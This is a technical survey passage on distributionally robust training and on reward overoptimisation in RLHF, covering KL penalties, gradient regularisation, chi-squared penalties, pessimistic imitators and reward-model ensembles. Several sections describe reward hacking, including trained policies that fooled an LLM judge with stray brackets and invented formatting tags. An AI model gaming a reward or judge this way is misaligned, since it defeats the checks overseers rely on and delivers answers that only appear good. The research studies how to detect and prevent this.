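Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that robust training with the zero-one loss gives the same classifier as ordinary training when the uncertainty set limits a divergence from the training distribution. In practice, training uses a smooth loss, and the robust objective can then change the classifier. For two-class problems, however, they show that the robust solution also solves ordinary training with a steeper loss, which gives more influence to examples the classifier gets badly wrong, including mislabelled ones. With unlimited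 data and no restriction on the model, robust training still leads to the same decisions as ordinary training.

These results are compatible with Namkoong and Duchi's experiment on HIV proteins, in which a robust objective lowered the error on the rare class. The overall error also fell, from about 6.3 to 5.6 per cent, so the worst-case zero-one loss must have fallen too. The robust objective may simply have been a better way to train that model.

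The objection doesn't apply when the adversary has to reweight whole groups. Suppose a tenth of the examples belong to a rare group and a classifier gets a tenth of all examples wrong. Its error on the rare group could be 100 per cent or 10 per cent, so two classifiers with the same average error can have very different errors on their worst group. Hu and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on eight datasets, using the class labels as groups. On the Adult dataset, ordinary training gave an error of 15.3 per cent, which rose to 30.4 per cent under the worst reweighting of the classes. Training against an adversary that reweighted single examples produced almost the same classifier, with errors of 15.4 and 30.4 per cent. When the adversary reweighted classes instead, the errors were 18.7 and 19.1 per cent. Training against the class adversary lowered the worst-case error on seven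 of the eight datasets without unusually strong regularisation, probably because the linear models were too simple to fit all the training data.

When designers have no groups defined in the data, Zhai and colleagues propose choosing a classifier at random for each prediction. If five classifiers are each right 90 per cent of the time, and at least four are right on every example, then picking one at random gives each example at most a 20 per cent chance of a wrong answer. CVaR at α = 0.1 is then 0.2, compared with 1 for any single classifier, while average accuracy stays at 90 per cent. Their method trains the classifiers one after another by *boosting*, which gives more weight to examples that earlier classifiers got wrong, and then calculates how often to use each one. On four datasets, including CelebA, it had much lower CVaR than ordinary training at small values of α.

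Randomising spreads mistakes more evenly without reducing their number. In the experiments, accuracy on the majority fell. Zhai and colleagues also point out that people can exploit the randomness, for instance by reapplying for a credit card until the system approves them. If an applicant whom the system should reject has a 20 per cent chance of approval on each attempt, the chance of at least one approval in five attempts is 67 per cent.

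### A comparison on hospital patients

Results on medical records were much less encouraging than those on Waterbirds. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used the records of 212,140 Stanford patients to predict death in hospital, stays of a week or more, and readmission within 30 days. They also used two other databases, of 21,139 and 30,680 patients, to predict deaths in intensive care. They grouped patients by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity, and compared ordinary training on all patients with five versions of group DRO. They also tried separate models for each group, equal sampling from the groups, and selecting models by their worst-group performance.

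These methods rarely beat ordinary training. In predicting deaths at Stanford, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.827, meaning that about 83 per cent of the time it assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. The AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.89 across age groups. Group DRO's only clear gain on this task was for patients aged 75 to 90, whose average calibration error (the gap between predicted and actual risk) fell by 0.0037 from 0.0068. When patients were grouped by age, it also made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients. In the intensive-care databases, ordinary training was best overall and for every group.

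All the neural networks used early stopping and *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so a complete lack of regularisation can't explain these results. However, the group DRO runs reused the dropout rate and network size that had worked best for ordinary training. Group DRO may still have needed stronger regularisation, as it did on CelebA.

More likely, the groups differ in how predictable their outcomes are. In the Stanford data, 4.1 per cent of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.7 per cent of those aged 18 to 30. A model that predicts only these rates has an average logistic loss of about 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger one. Group DRO gives the older patients more weight because their loss is higher, even if no model could predict their deaths much better. Consistent with this, the version that first subtracted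 the loss due to the death rate did the least damage in the comparison by age. On Waterbirds, by contrast, a model can improve by using the bird's shape, which identifies it against any background.

Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping a particular group may require more data from it, or new measurements that make its outcomes easier to predict. They could not detect moderate gains in some groups because the groups were too small. The AUC for patients aged 18 to 30, for example, had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.80.

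### Starting from large pretrained networks

Most designers now adapt a large network pretrained on other data. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found that larger pretrained networks consistently did better on the worst groups of Waterbirds and MultiNLI, even with ordinary training. But size doesn't solve the problem. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) trained linear classifiers on the outputs of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 7.9 per cent with a smaller version of CLIP and 65.9 per cent with a larger one. On CelebA, it was 11.9 and 28.3 per cent, although average accuracy was 94.7 per cent with both versions.

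Ordinary training can even remove robustness that a pretrained network had. On CelebA, the same two versions of CLIP scored 53.4 and 66.9 per cent on the worst group without further training, when they compared each image with written descriptions of the groups. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) likewise reports that training a linear classifier, or tuning the text that CLIP receives, may reduce performance on the worst group.

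Recent comparisons suggest that worst-case objectives still help, though often by less than on the original image datasets. In *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026), which combines several models, a distributionally robust objective raised accuracy from 67.1 to 69.9 per cent under the largest shift but lowered it from 78.5 to 77.5 per cent without a shift. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapted models pretrained on tabular data. Its robust method averaged 73.7 per cent worst-group accuracy across five benchmarks, compared with 71.8 per cent for standard group DRO. With estimated instead of true group labels, it averaged 72.6 per cent.

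Regularising towards the pretrained network can also help the worst group. *Mixout* does this by randomly resetting some weights to their pretrained values during training. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) found that standard Mixout had the highest worst-group accuracy of the existing methods tested, at 67.6 per cent, and that a new variant reached 69.0 per cent. The strong penalty on Waterbirds pulled weights towards zero, which is a much less informative prior than a network that already has useful features.

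Group DRO remains harder to train than the ordinary objective. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) starts with equal group weights because, early in training, the method is very sensitive to the initial weights and to noisy examples from small groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used training sets of about 800 examples and found that group DRO generally corrected more errors than retraining only the last layer, but took longer. On one artificial dataset, group DRO raised accuracy on the minority from almost zero to about 50% but lowered accuracy on the majority.

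The regularisation strength is also hard to choose. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) tunes such settings automatically using the worst group's validation loss, and finds that predicted group labels for the training data don't have to be precise. When there are many groups, though, which one does worst on the validation data may be partly due to chance. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that, in this case, selecting settings by the average of the three worst groups gave higher worst-group accuracy on new data than selecting by the worst group alone.

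A designer can tell whether a classifier needs both defences by comparing the worst group's accuracy on training and new data. If accuracy is nearly perfect in training but poor on new data, the classifier needs regularisation strong enough to leave some training errors, and group DRO to keep those errors from falling mainly on the rare group. If the worst group already does badly in training, as it may with a small model or a linear classifier on fixed features, group DRO can help without extra regularisation. But if the group still does badly when it gets more weight or a model of its own, the available data may lack the information needed to predict its outcomes well, and neither defence can supply that information.

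## Keeping a policy close to a reference policy when the reward is learned

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to a question, so developers fit a reward to people's judgements and train a language model to maximise it. Because this training favours answers that the learned reward overrates, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained policy close to an earlier one, called the reference policy.

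### From preferences to a penalised objective

A language model gives each possible answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(a|x)$, so it is a policy whose action is a whole answer. Developers first train it on answers that people have written, and this version becomes the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They then draw pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which is better. From these comparisons they train a *reward model*, a second network that outputs a score $\hat r(x,a)$. It usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

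$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

An answer that leads by 1 point wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that leads by 3 points wins 95 per cent. Finally, reinforcement learning changes the policy to raise

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The KL divergence is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and β sets its price. Derman and colleagues' equivalence gives this penalty one interpretation as planning for wrong rewards, though with an uncertainty set that is hard to interpret.

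The best policy under this objective has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(a|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)\,e^{\hat r(x,a)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $\hat r=\beta\ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\ln Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into $\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^*)$ for any policy π. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is at most zero and reaches zero only when π equals π\*.

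The adversary behind the entropic risk used the same exponential with the opposite sign (and with 1/β in place of this β), so it made low returns more likely. Training makes high scores more likely, including those that are high only because the learned reward is wrong.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The reward model gives them proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 5, but their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so it badly overrates the third answer.

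| Penalty weight β | Probability of the third answer | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01 | 1.33 | 1.28 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.44 | 1.31 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 1.62 | 1.32 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.46 | 1.12 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 4.72 | 0.15 | 3.95 |

As β decreases, the true reward first rises, because training moves probability from the first answer to the better second one. It then falls as the third answer gains probability. Each halving of β squares the third answer's factor $e^{5/\beta}$, which goes from 3.5 at β = 4 to about 22,000 at β = 0.5. The expected proxy reward rises throughout, so a designer who tracks only that number won't see the decline in true reward, which researchers call *reward overoptimisation*. In this example, even the best β, about 2.3, improves the true reward by less than 0.05 points over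 the reference policy.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing this curve with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then score every trained policy with both the proxy and the gold model.

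They optimised the proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the reference policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

$$d\,(a-b\,d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad d\,(a-b\ln d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000, which makes it more than a convenient fit. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. Larger policies gained less from training, and their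 gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

The fall in gold reward shows that the proxy's errors are not just independent, normally distributed noise. With such noise, as in Hu and Tang's formula for the optimiser's curse, searching harder never makes the chosen option worse.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. A heavier penalty gave a higher proxy reward at the same divergence, but the gold reward depended only on the divergence. The penalty therefore had about the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm also limits how much the policy changes in each update, which slows its departure from the reference policy even when β is zero.

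Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) rearranges the formula for π\* to express $\hat r$ as $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only differences in reward, so developers can put the policy's own probabilities into the preference model and train on the comparisons directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the overoptimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods of this kind, with quality judged by GPT-4.

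How far a policy can usefully move depends on how much the comparisons reveal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified world in which every answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and each prompt admits a random share p of all answers. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, no policy can beat the reference policy by more than

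$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt, and nothing in the data helps to choose among the others. Applying the shortcut formula for the optimiser's curse to 2pM options gives the limit from the data, apart from the added 1. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 40 per cent.

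Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in gold reward. The independence assumption is strong, since a real reward model also generalises from one answer to similar ones, but the fit suggests the logarithm is about right. A β that suits one dataset is probably too high for a dataset a hundred times larger.

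### Where developers drop the penalty

Language models also train on rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final number in a calculation is correct. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two open models from 2025, left out the KL penalty. The penalty slows training and may not improve results, and without it the policy can move further from its starting model. The team behind Kimi K2 kept the penalty to stabilise training.

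Ackermann and colleagues tested both choices on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. They trained models from the Qwen 2.5 family with two kinds of reward. In one, a program checked the answer and its format. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters replaced the program's check of the answer and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The judge could see the right answer. These are the percentages of test problems solved:

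| Reward and size of the trained model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. This supports developers' practice of leaving the penalty out for such rewards. With the judge, the larger model ended far below its starting point without regularisation. Unregularised policies learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags. The smaller model's results are averages of three runs. The larger model's come from single runs, so a difference like 72.9 against 72.4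 means little, but the collapse to 1.9 is too large to dismiss.

Even when a program checks the answers, the reward can misdirect training. On MATH, a harder set of problems, training without regularisation first improved accuracy at every difficulty level. After 250 steps, accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent, while accuracy on the easiest continued to improve slightly. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest fifth reached 16.2 per cent.

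### Preferring flat peaks in the reward

*Gradient regularisation* doesn't tie the policy to a reference. If J(φ) is the expected proxy reward of a network with weights φ, training maximises

$$J(\varphi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\varphi)\rVert^2,$$

where ∇J is the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, but close to the top of a sharp peak it is already large. The penalty therefore steers training towards broad peaks, where small changes to the network hardly affect the reward.

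The argument for preferring broad peaks assumes that answers with nearly the same meaning deserve nearly the same reward. If the reward model gives one answer 2 points and another, which differs only by some stray brackets, 5 points, at least one score must be wrong. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this argument. A broad peak in the weights implies a broad peak in the space of answers, where few pairs of similar answers have very different scores. Each such pair adds to the reward model's error, so a policy on a broad peak reduces this source of error.

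The program approximates the penalty from the difference between two gradients, the second calculated after shifting the weights slightly along the first. This avoids the second derivatives that an exact calculation would need. In one setup it raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the answers takes 7.4 seconds.

*Reference resets* have a similar effect, but less directly. At regular intervals, the current policy becomes the new reference for the KL penalty. In theory this offers no protection, because each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ again. After i rounds, the optimum is the same as with a penalty of β/i towards the original reference. In the three-answer example, eight rounds at β = 4 lead to the policy for β = 0.5, which has a true reward of 0.15.

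In practice, resets helped three of the four models tested on summarising Reddit posts. For a model with 1 billion parameters, they raised the share of summaries that a gold model preferred to a human-written one from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent. Two other models gained 8 and 16 points, and the fourth lost half a point. Lowering β from the start did not match resets, so the benefit must come from the path of training rather than its theoretical end point. Ackermann and colleagues found that once the reward had levelled off within a round, the gradient shrank, and the sharpness of the peak and the reward model's error fell with it, so each new round began with a more accurate reward.

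On general instructions, a model with 3 billion parameters won 44.2 per cent of comparisons when trained without regularisation, 52.8 per cent with a KL penalty, 49.2 per cent with resets and 59.2 per cent with gradient regularisation. The same commercial model supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the comparison doesn't establish that people would agree with its judgements. Gradient regularisation helped most when the reward model was inaccurate. With the most accurate reward model, resets did slightly better.

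The proof assumes that actions are continuous and normally distributed around a mean, whereas language models produce discrete tokens. It also assumes that the true reward changes gradually, but in mathematics one wrong digit can ruin an answer. A more serious problem is that a reward model might have a broad peak in the wrong place. Gradient regularisation could then steer the policy towards the kind of error it is meant to avoid, and a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. Ackermann and colleagues did not observe this, but a mild, steady preference for longer answers seems a plausible example, since such an error has no sharp peak.

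### Reward errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if extreme errors in the learned reward are common enough. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns are a standard example. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then some policy has an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

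The proof uses a policy that raises the probability of answers scoring above some threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the expected reward. Suppose the chance of a score above t is $1/t^3$ under the reference policy, and the target is a gain of 10 points. Scores above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion, and raising it to 1 per cent gives a KL divergence of 0.15. Scores above a million are far rarer, but raising their probability to one in 100,000 is enough, and the KL divergence is then only 0.0003. If the chance of a score above t is instead $e^{-t}$, which isn't heavy-tailed, any policy that gains 10 points has a KL divergence of at least 7.6.

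The formula for π\* also fails when the tail is heavy, because the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ under the reference policy is infinite at every β. If the true reward is *not* heavy-tailed, a policy whose divergence is near zero can hardly raise the true reward, so the policy in the proof is no more useful than the reference policy despite its enormous proxy reward. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training might not find them.

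Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty raises the expected true reward without bound if the error and the true reward are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. Independence matters as much as the tails. In the three-answer example, the rewards are between 0 and 5, so there is no tail, but the true reward still collapses because the overrated answer is also the worst one. Kwa and colleagues think that a similar dependence between the error and the true reward probably explains the decline in Gao and colleagues' curves.

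They also looked at two real reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 answers from a chat model, and the scores followed a bell curve fairly closely. The distribution of its scores on 30,000 random strings of text was harder to classify. A search for inputs with extreme scores found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. A policy that used this input 1 per cent of the time would gain about 0.02 points but add 13.35 units of divergence, so exploiting it would be pointless.

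This is reassuring evidence about those two models, but the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about errors, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. Rewards for other tasks may behave differently; a trading system's profits, for example, have heavy tails. Capping the reward removes the tail, but it also leaves the trading system with no reason to prefer a large loss to a catastrophic one.

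### A steeper penalty

The KL divergence charges for the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, and logarithms grow slowly. Making an answer a hundred times more likely adds only 4.6 to its logarithm. The chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}\right]-1,$$

charges for the ratio itself. In the three-answer example, the policy at β = 0.5 has a KL divergence of 3.95 and a chi-squared divergence of 82.

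*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that this ratio is the right measure of how far to trust a reward model. The model learned from the reference policy's answers, so its typical error on them is small. Its average error on a new policy's answers can be up to $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ times its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers. In the example, that root-mean-square error is 0.5, because the only mistake is 5 points on an answer with probability 0.01. At β = 0.5 the factor is 9.1, so the average error can be at most 4.57 points, and it is actually 4.56. A chi-squared penalty thus subtracts a worst-case error from the reward, much as MOPO does for an uncertain model of the environment.

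With this penalty, Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed to match any given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. Earlier work had found that, with a KL penalty, the amount needed can depend on the worst-covered policy available. Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with a function that also grows with the ratio itself. The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that no method can offer the same guarantee for preferences without that structure, such as circular ones.

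Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive the same divergence from a definition of reward hacking. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy. In the example, the correlation is 0.57, and by this definition the policies at β = 1 and β = 0.5 hack the reward, while the one at β = 2 doesn't. The definition covers proxies with very large errors where the reference policy seldom goes. An adversary with a fixed limit on each reward error cannot represent such proxies.

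A correlation of ρ is enough to guarantee an improvement, provided that the policy stays close. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. No policy can raise the average of the remainder by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

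A weaker correlation calls for a heavier penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the resulting penalty weight as $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation, and bases its own method on the same framework. The designer still has to estimate ρ, which requires some reliable judgements of the true reward.

A chi-squared penalty does much better than a KL penalty on the three answers. With weight λ on the divergence, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $1+(\hat r-1.33)/2\lambda$, where 1.33 is the average proxy reward before training, as long as no probability becomes negative. This multiplier grows linearly with the reward, not exponentially as it does with a KL penalty. At λ = 0.165 the probabilities are 0, 0.88 and 0.12, and the expected true reward is 1.76, compared with a maximum of 1.32 for the KL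 penalty. The inequality guarantees a gain of 0.56 standard deviations at this λ, and the actual gain is 1.01. But lowering λ to 0.05 reduces the expected true reward to 1.35, and at 0.015 the policy always gives the worthless third answer.

The steeper penalty also prevents the policy from exploiting heavy tails as it did in the earlier case. Raising a probability from one in a billion to 1 per cent produces a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. In general, the gain in proxy reward is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy. If the tail is so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite, this bound no longer limits the gain.

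Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the states and actions that two policies visit over a whole run, called their *occupancy measures*, instead of their choices in each state. This matters more for a robot that takes many steps than for a model that gives a single answer. Suppose the cleaning robot's new policy differs from the reference only at one door, where it turns left instead of right and then spends the evening in a laboratory. A penalty on choices applies only to the turn, while a penalty on occupancy applies to every step in the laboratory. They estimate the divergence by training another network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

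They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar regulation and RLHF. In the traffic task, the true goal was a short total commute and the proxy was average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. In all the environments, penalising differences in occupancy led to a higher true reward than penalising differences in choices, and the chi-squared version was less sensitive to the penalty's weight than the KL version. Kwa and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies to a KL penalty on occupancy, so switching the penalty from choices to occupancy does not by itself remove the weakness.

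### Measuring distance inside the reward model

Penalties on word probabilities also restrain harmless changes. The KL penalty applies in full to words the reference policy would rarely choose, even if the answer has the same content as one from that policy. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures distance in the reward model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from an answer before producing a score.

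They first train the reward model to keep information that helps to predict people's preferences and discard the rest, so that incidental features such as length have less influence. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that answers that exploited the reward were consistently outliers in the reward model's internal representation, while normal answers stayed close to those of the language model before reinforcement learning. They used GPT-4 to identify which answers exploited the reward.

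The penalty grows with the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how many standard deviations an answer lies from the average of the earlier model's answers, allowing for correlations between features. If length normally varies a lot and the use of brackets hardly varies, a few extra brackets increase the distance more than a few extra sentences. Miao and colleagues prove that this penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective within the representation. They also monitor the distance during training. If answers normally follow a bell curve in the representation, only 1 per cent should exceed a known distance, so a rising share of outliers is a sign to stop.

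The method depends on what the reward model represents. An exploit may not appear as an outlier if it relies on a feature the model has discarded, as when a false claim reads exactly like a true one. Developers can also train several reward models and distrust answers that the models score differently.

### When the reference policy is only an imitation

Every penalty in this section relies on the reference policy being safe. Developers usually get that policy by training a network to imitate people, and the network has errors of its own. Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to an imitator and still do things that the imitated person would never do.

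Suppose the third answer in the example is one that a trusted expert would never write. A KL penalty towards the expert's true policy would then be infinite for any policy that might write it. But the imitator gives this answer a probability of 1 per cent because its data don't rule it out. A policy that writes the answer every time therefore has a KL divergence of only 4.6 from the imitator, and a high enough reward will outweigh the penalty.

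More careful averaging over possible experts doesn't fix this. A *Bayesian imitator* considers many hypotheses about the expert and weights their predictions by how well each fits the data. Suppose three equally plausible hypotheses remain:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis B | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | – |
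| Hypothesis C | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.02 | – |
| Bayesian imitator (average) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator (minimum) | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.04 |

The average gives the third answer a positive probability if at least one hypothesis does. In unfamiliar situations the data rule out little, so many strange actions will have some probability, and an optimiser can search among them for the one with the highest reward.

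Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the reference instead. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system declines to act and asks a person. If the set of hypotheses includes the truth, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the expert would, and a KL penalty towards it is at least as strict as one towards the expert. In the example, no finite reward could make the third answer worthwhile.

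Cohen and colleagues summarise the penalty towards a Bayesian imitator as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do", and the penalty towards a pessimistic one as "Don't do anything I might never do". The second rule is much safer in unfamiliar situations, but the hypotheses also disagree most in those situations, so the system will keep needing people to answer its questions.

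## Lowering rewards about which the reward model is uncertain

A penalty for moving away from a reference policy discourages every change, including those the reward model scores correctly. Developers can instead lower the reward only for answers whose scores are doubtful, which leaves the policy free to change where the scores are more reliable. A single reward model gives each answer one score and no measure of that score's reliability, so developers train several reward models and treat the spread of their scores as a measure of uncertainty, much as MOPO does with models of a robot's environment.

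### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose k reward models give an answer the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning them into one reward:

- the *mean*, $\bar r=\frac1k\sum_i r_i$;
- the *minimum*, $\min_i r_i$;
- the *variance rule*, $\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2$, where λ sets the price of disagreement.

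Taking the mean of the models' scores offers only limited protection. If one of five models overrates an answer by 10 points, the mean still rises by 2 points, and training can exploit that. Taking the minimum prevents this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer, but a good answer then gets a low reward if even one model mistakenly scores it low. The variance rule lies between the two, and the designer has to choose λ.

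The scores also need a common zero. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so a reward model that adds 10 points to every answer to some prompt predicts the same preferences as before. But its scores for that prompt will almost never be the ensemble's minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) solve this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which centres them near zero.

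### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from the entropic risk. They treat an answer's reward as uncertain, with each model's score equally likely to be right. If the adversary pays β times the KL divergence for reweighting the scores, the worst case is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\ln\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

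Here β replaces 1/β in the earlier formula for entropic risk, so a small β means strong caution. The formula approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks towards zero. For normally distributed scores, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, the variance rule is an approximation that ignores skewness and higher-order terms.

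Suppose eight of ten models score an answer 4 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 3 and the variance is 4.

| β | Exact formula | Variance rule | Weight on the two low scores | Optimistic formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 40% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 97% | 3.8 |
| 0.2 | −0.7 | −7 | nearly 100% | 4.0 |

At β = 0.2 the variance rule gives a reward far below every model's score, so no weighted average of the ten scores could produce it. Unlike the exact formula, the variance rule can also lower the reward when scores rise. If the eight favourable models' scores rose from 4 to 5, the reward at β = 1 would fall from 1.0 to 0.9, because the variance penalty would grow by more than the mean.

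The last column comes from treating uncertainty as a reason for optimism. With a known reward, training under a KL penalty multiplies an answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. At β = 1, the multiplier is 54.6 under eight of the models and 0.37 under the other two. The version of Bayes' rule that Hahami and colleagues consider averages these multipliers. The average is 43.8, which corresponds to a reward of 3.8. Large multipliers dominate such an average, so disagreement raises the reward above the mean, and training would favour the answers that some model may have overrated. The pessimistic formula instead averages the reciprocals of the multipliers and inverts the result, which gives a multiplier of 1.8.

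Hahami and colleagues offer a derivation but no experiments. They recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate the finer shape of a distribution. With five models, even the estimate of the variance has a typical relative error of about 71 per cent. But this default goes badly wrong in the worked example, and reward hacking could plausibly produce a similar split, in which most of the models wrongly give a trick a high score and a minority don't.

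### Ensembles with simulated preferences

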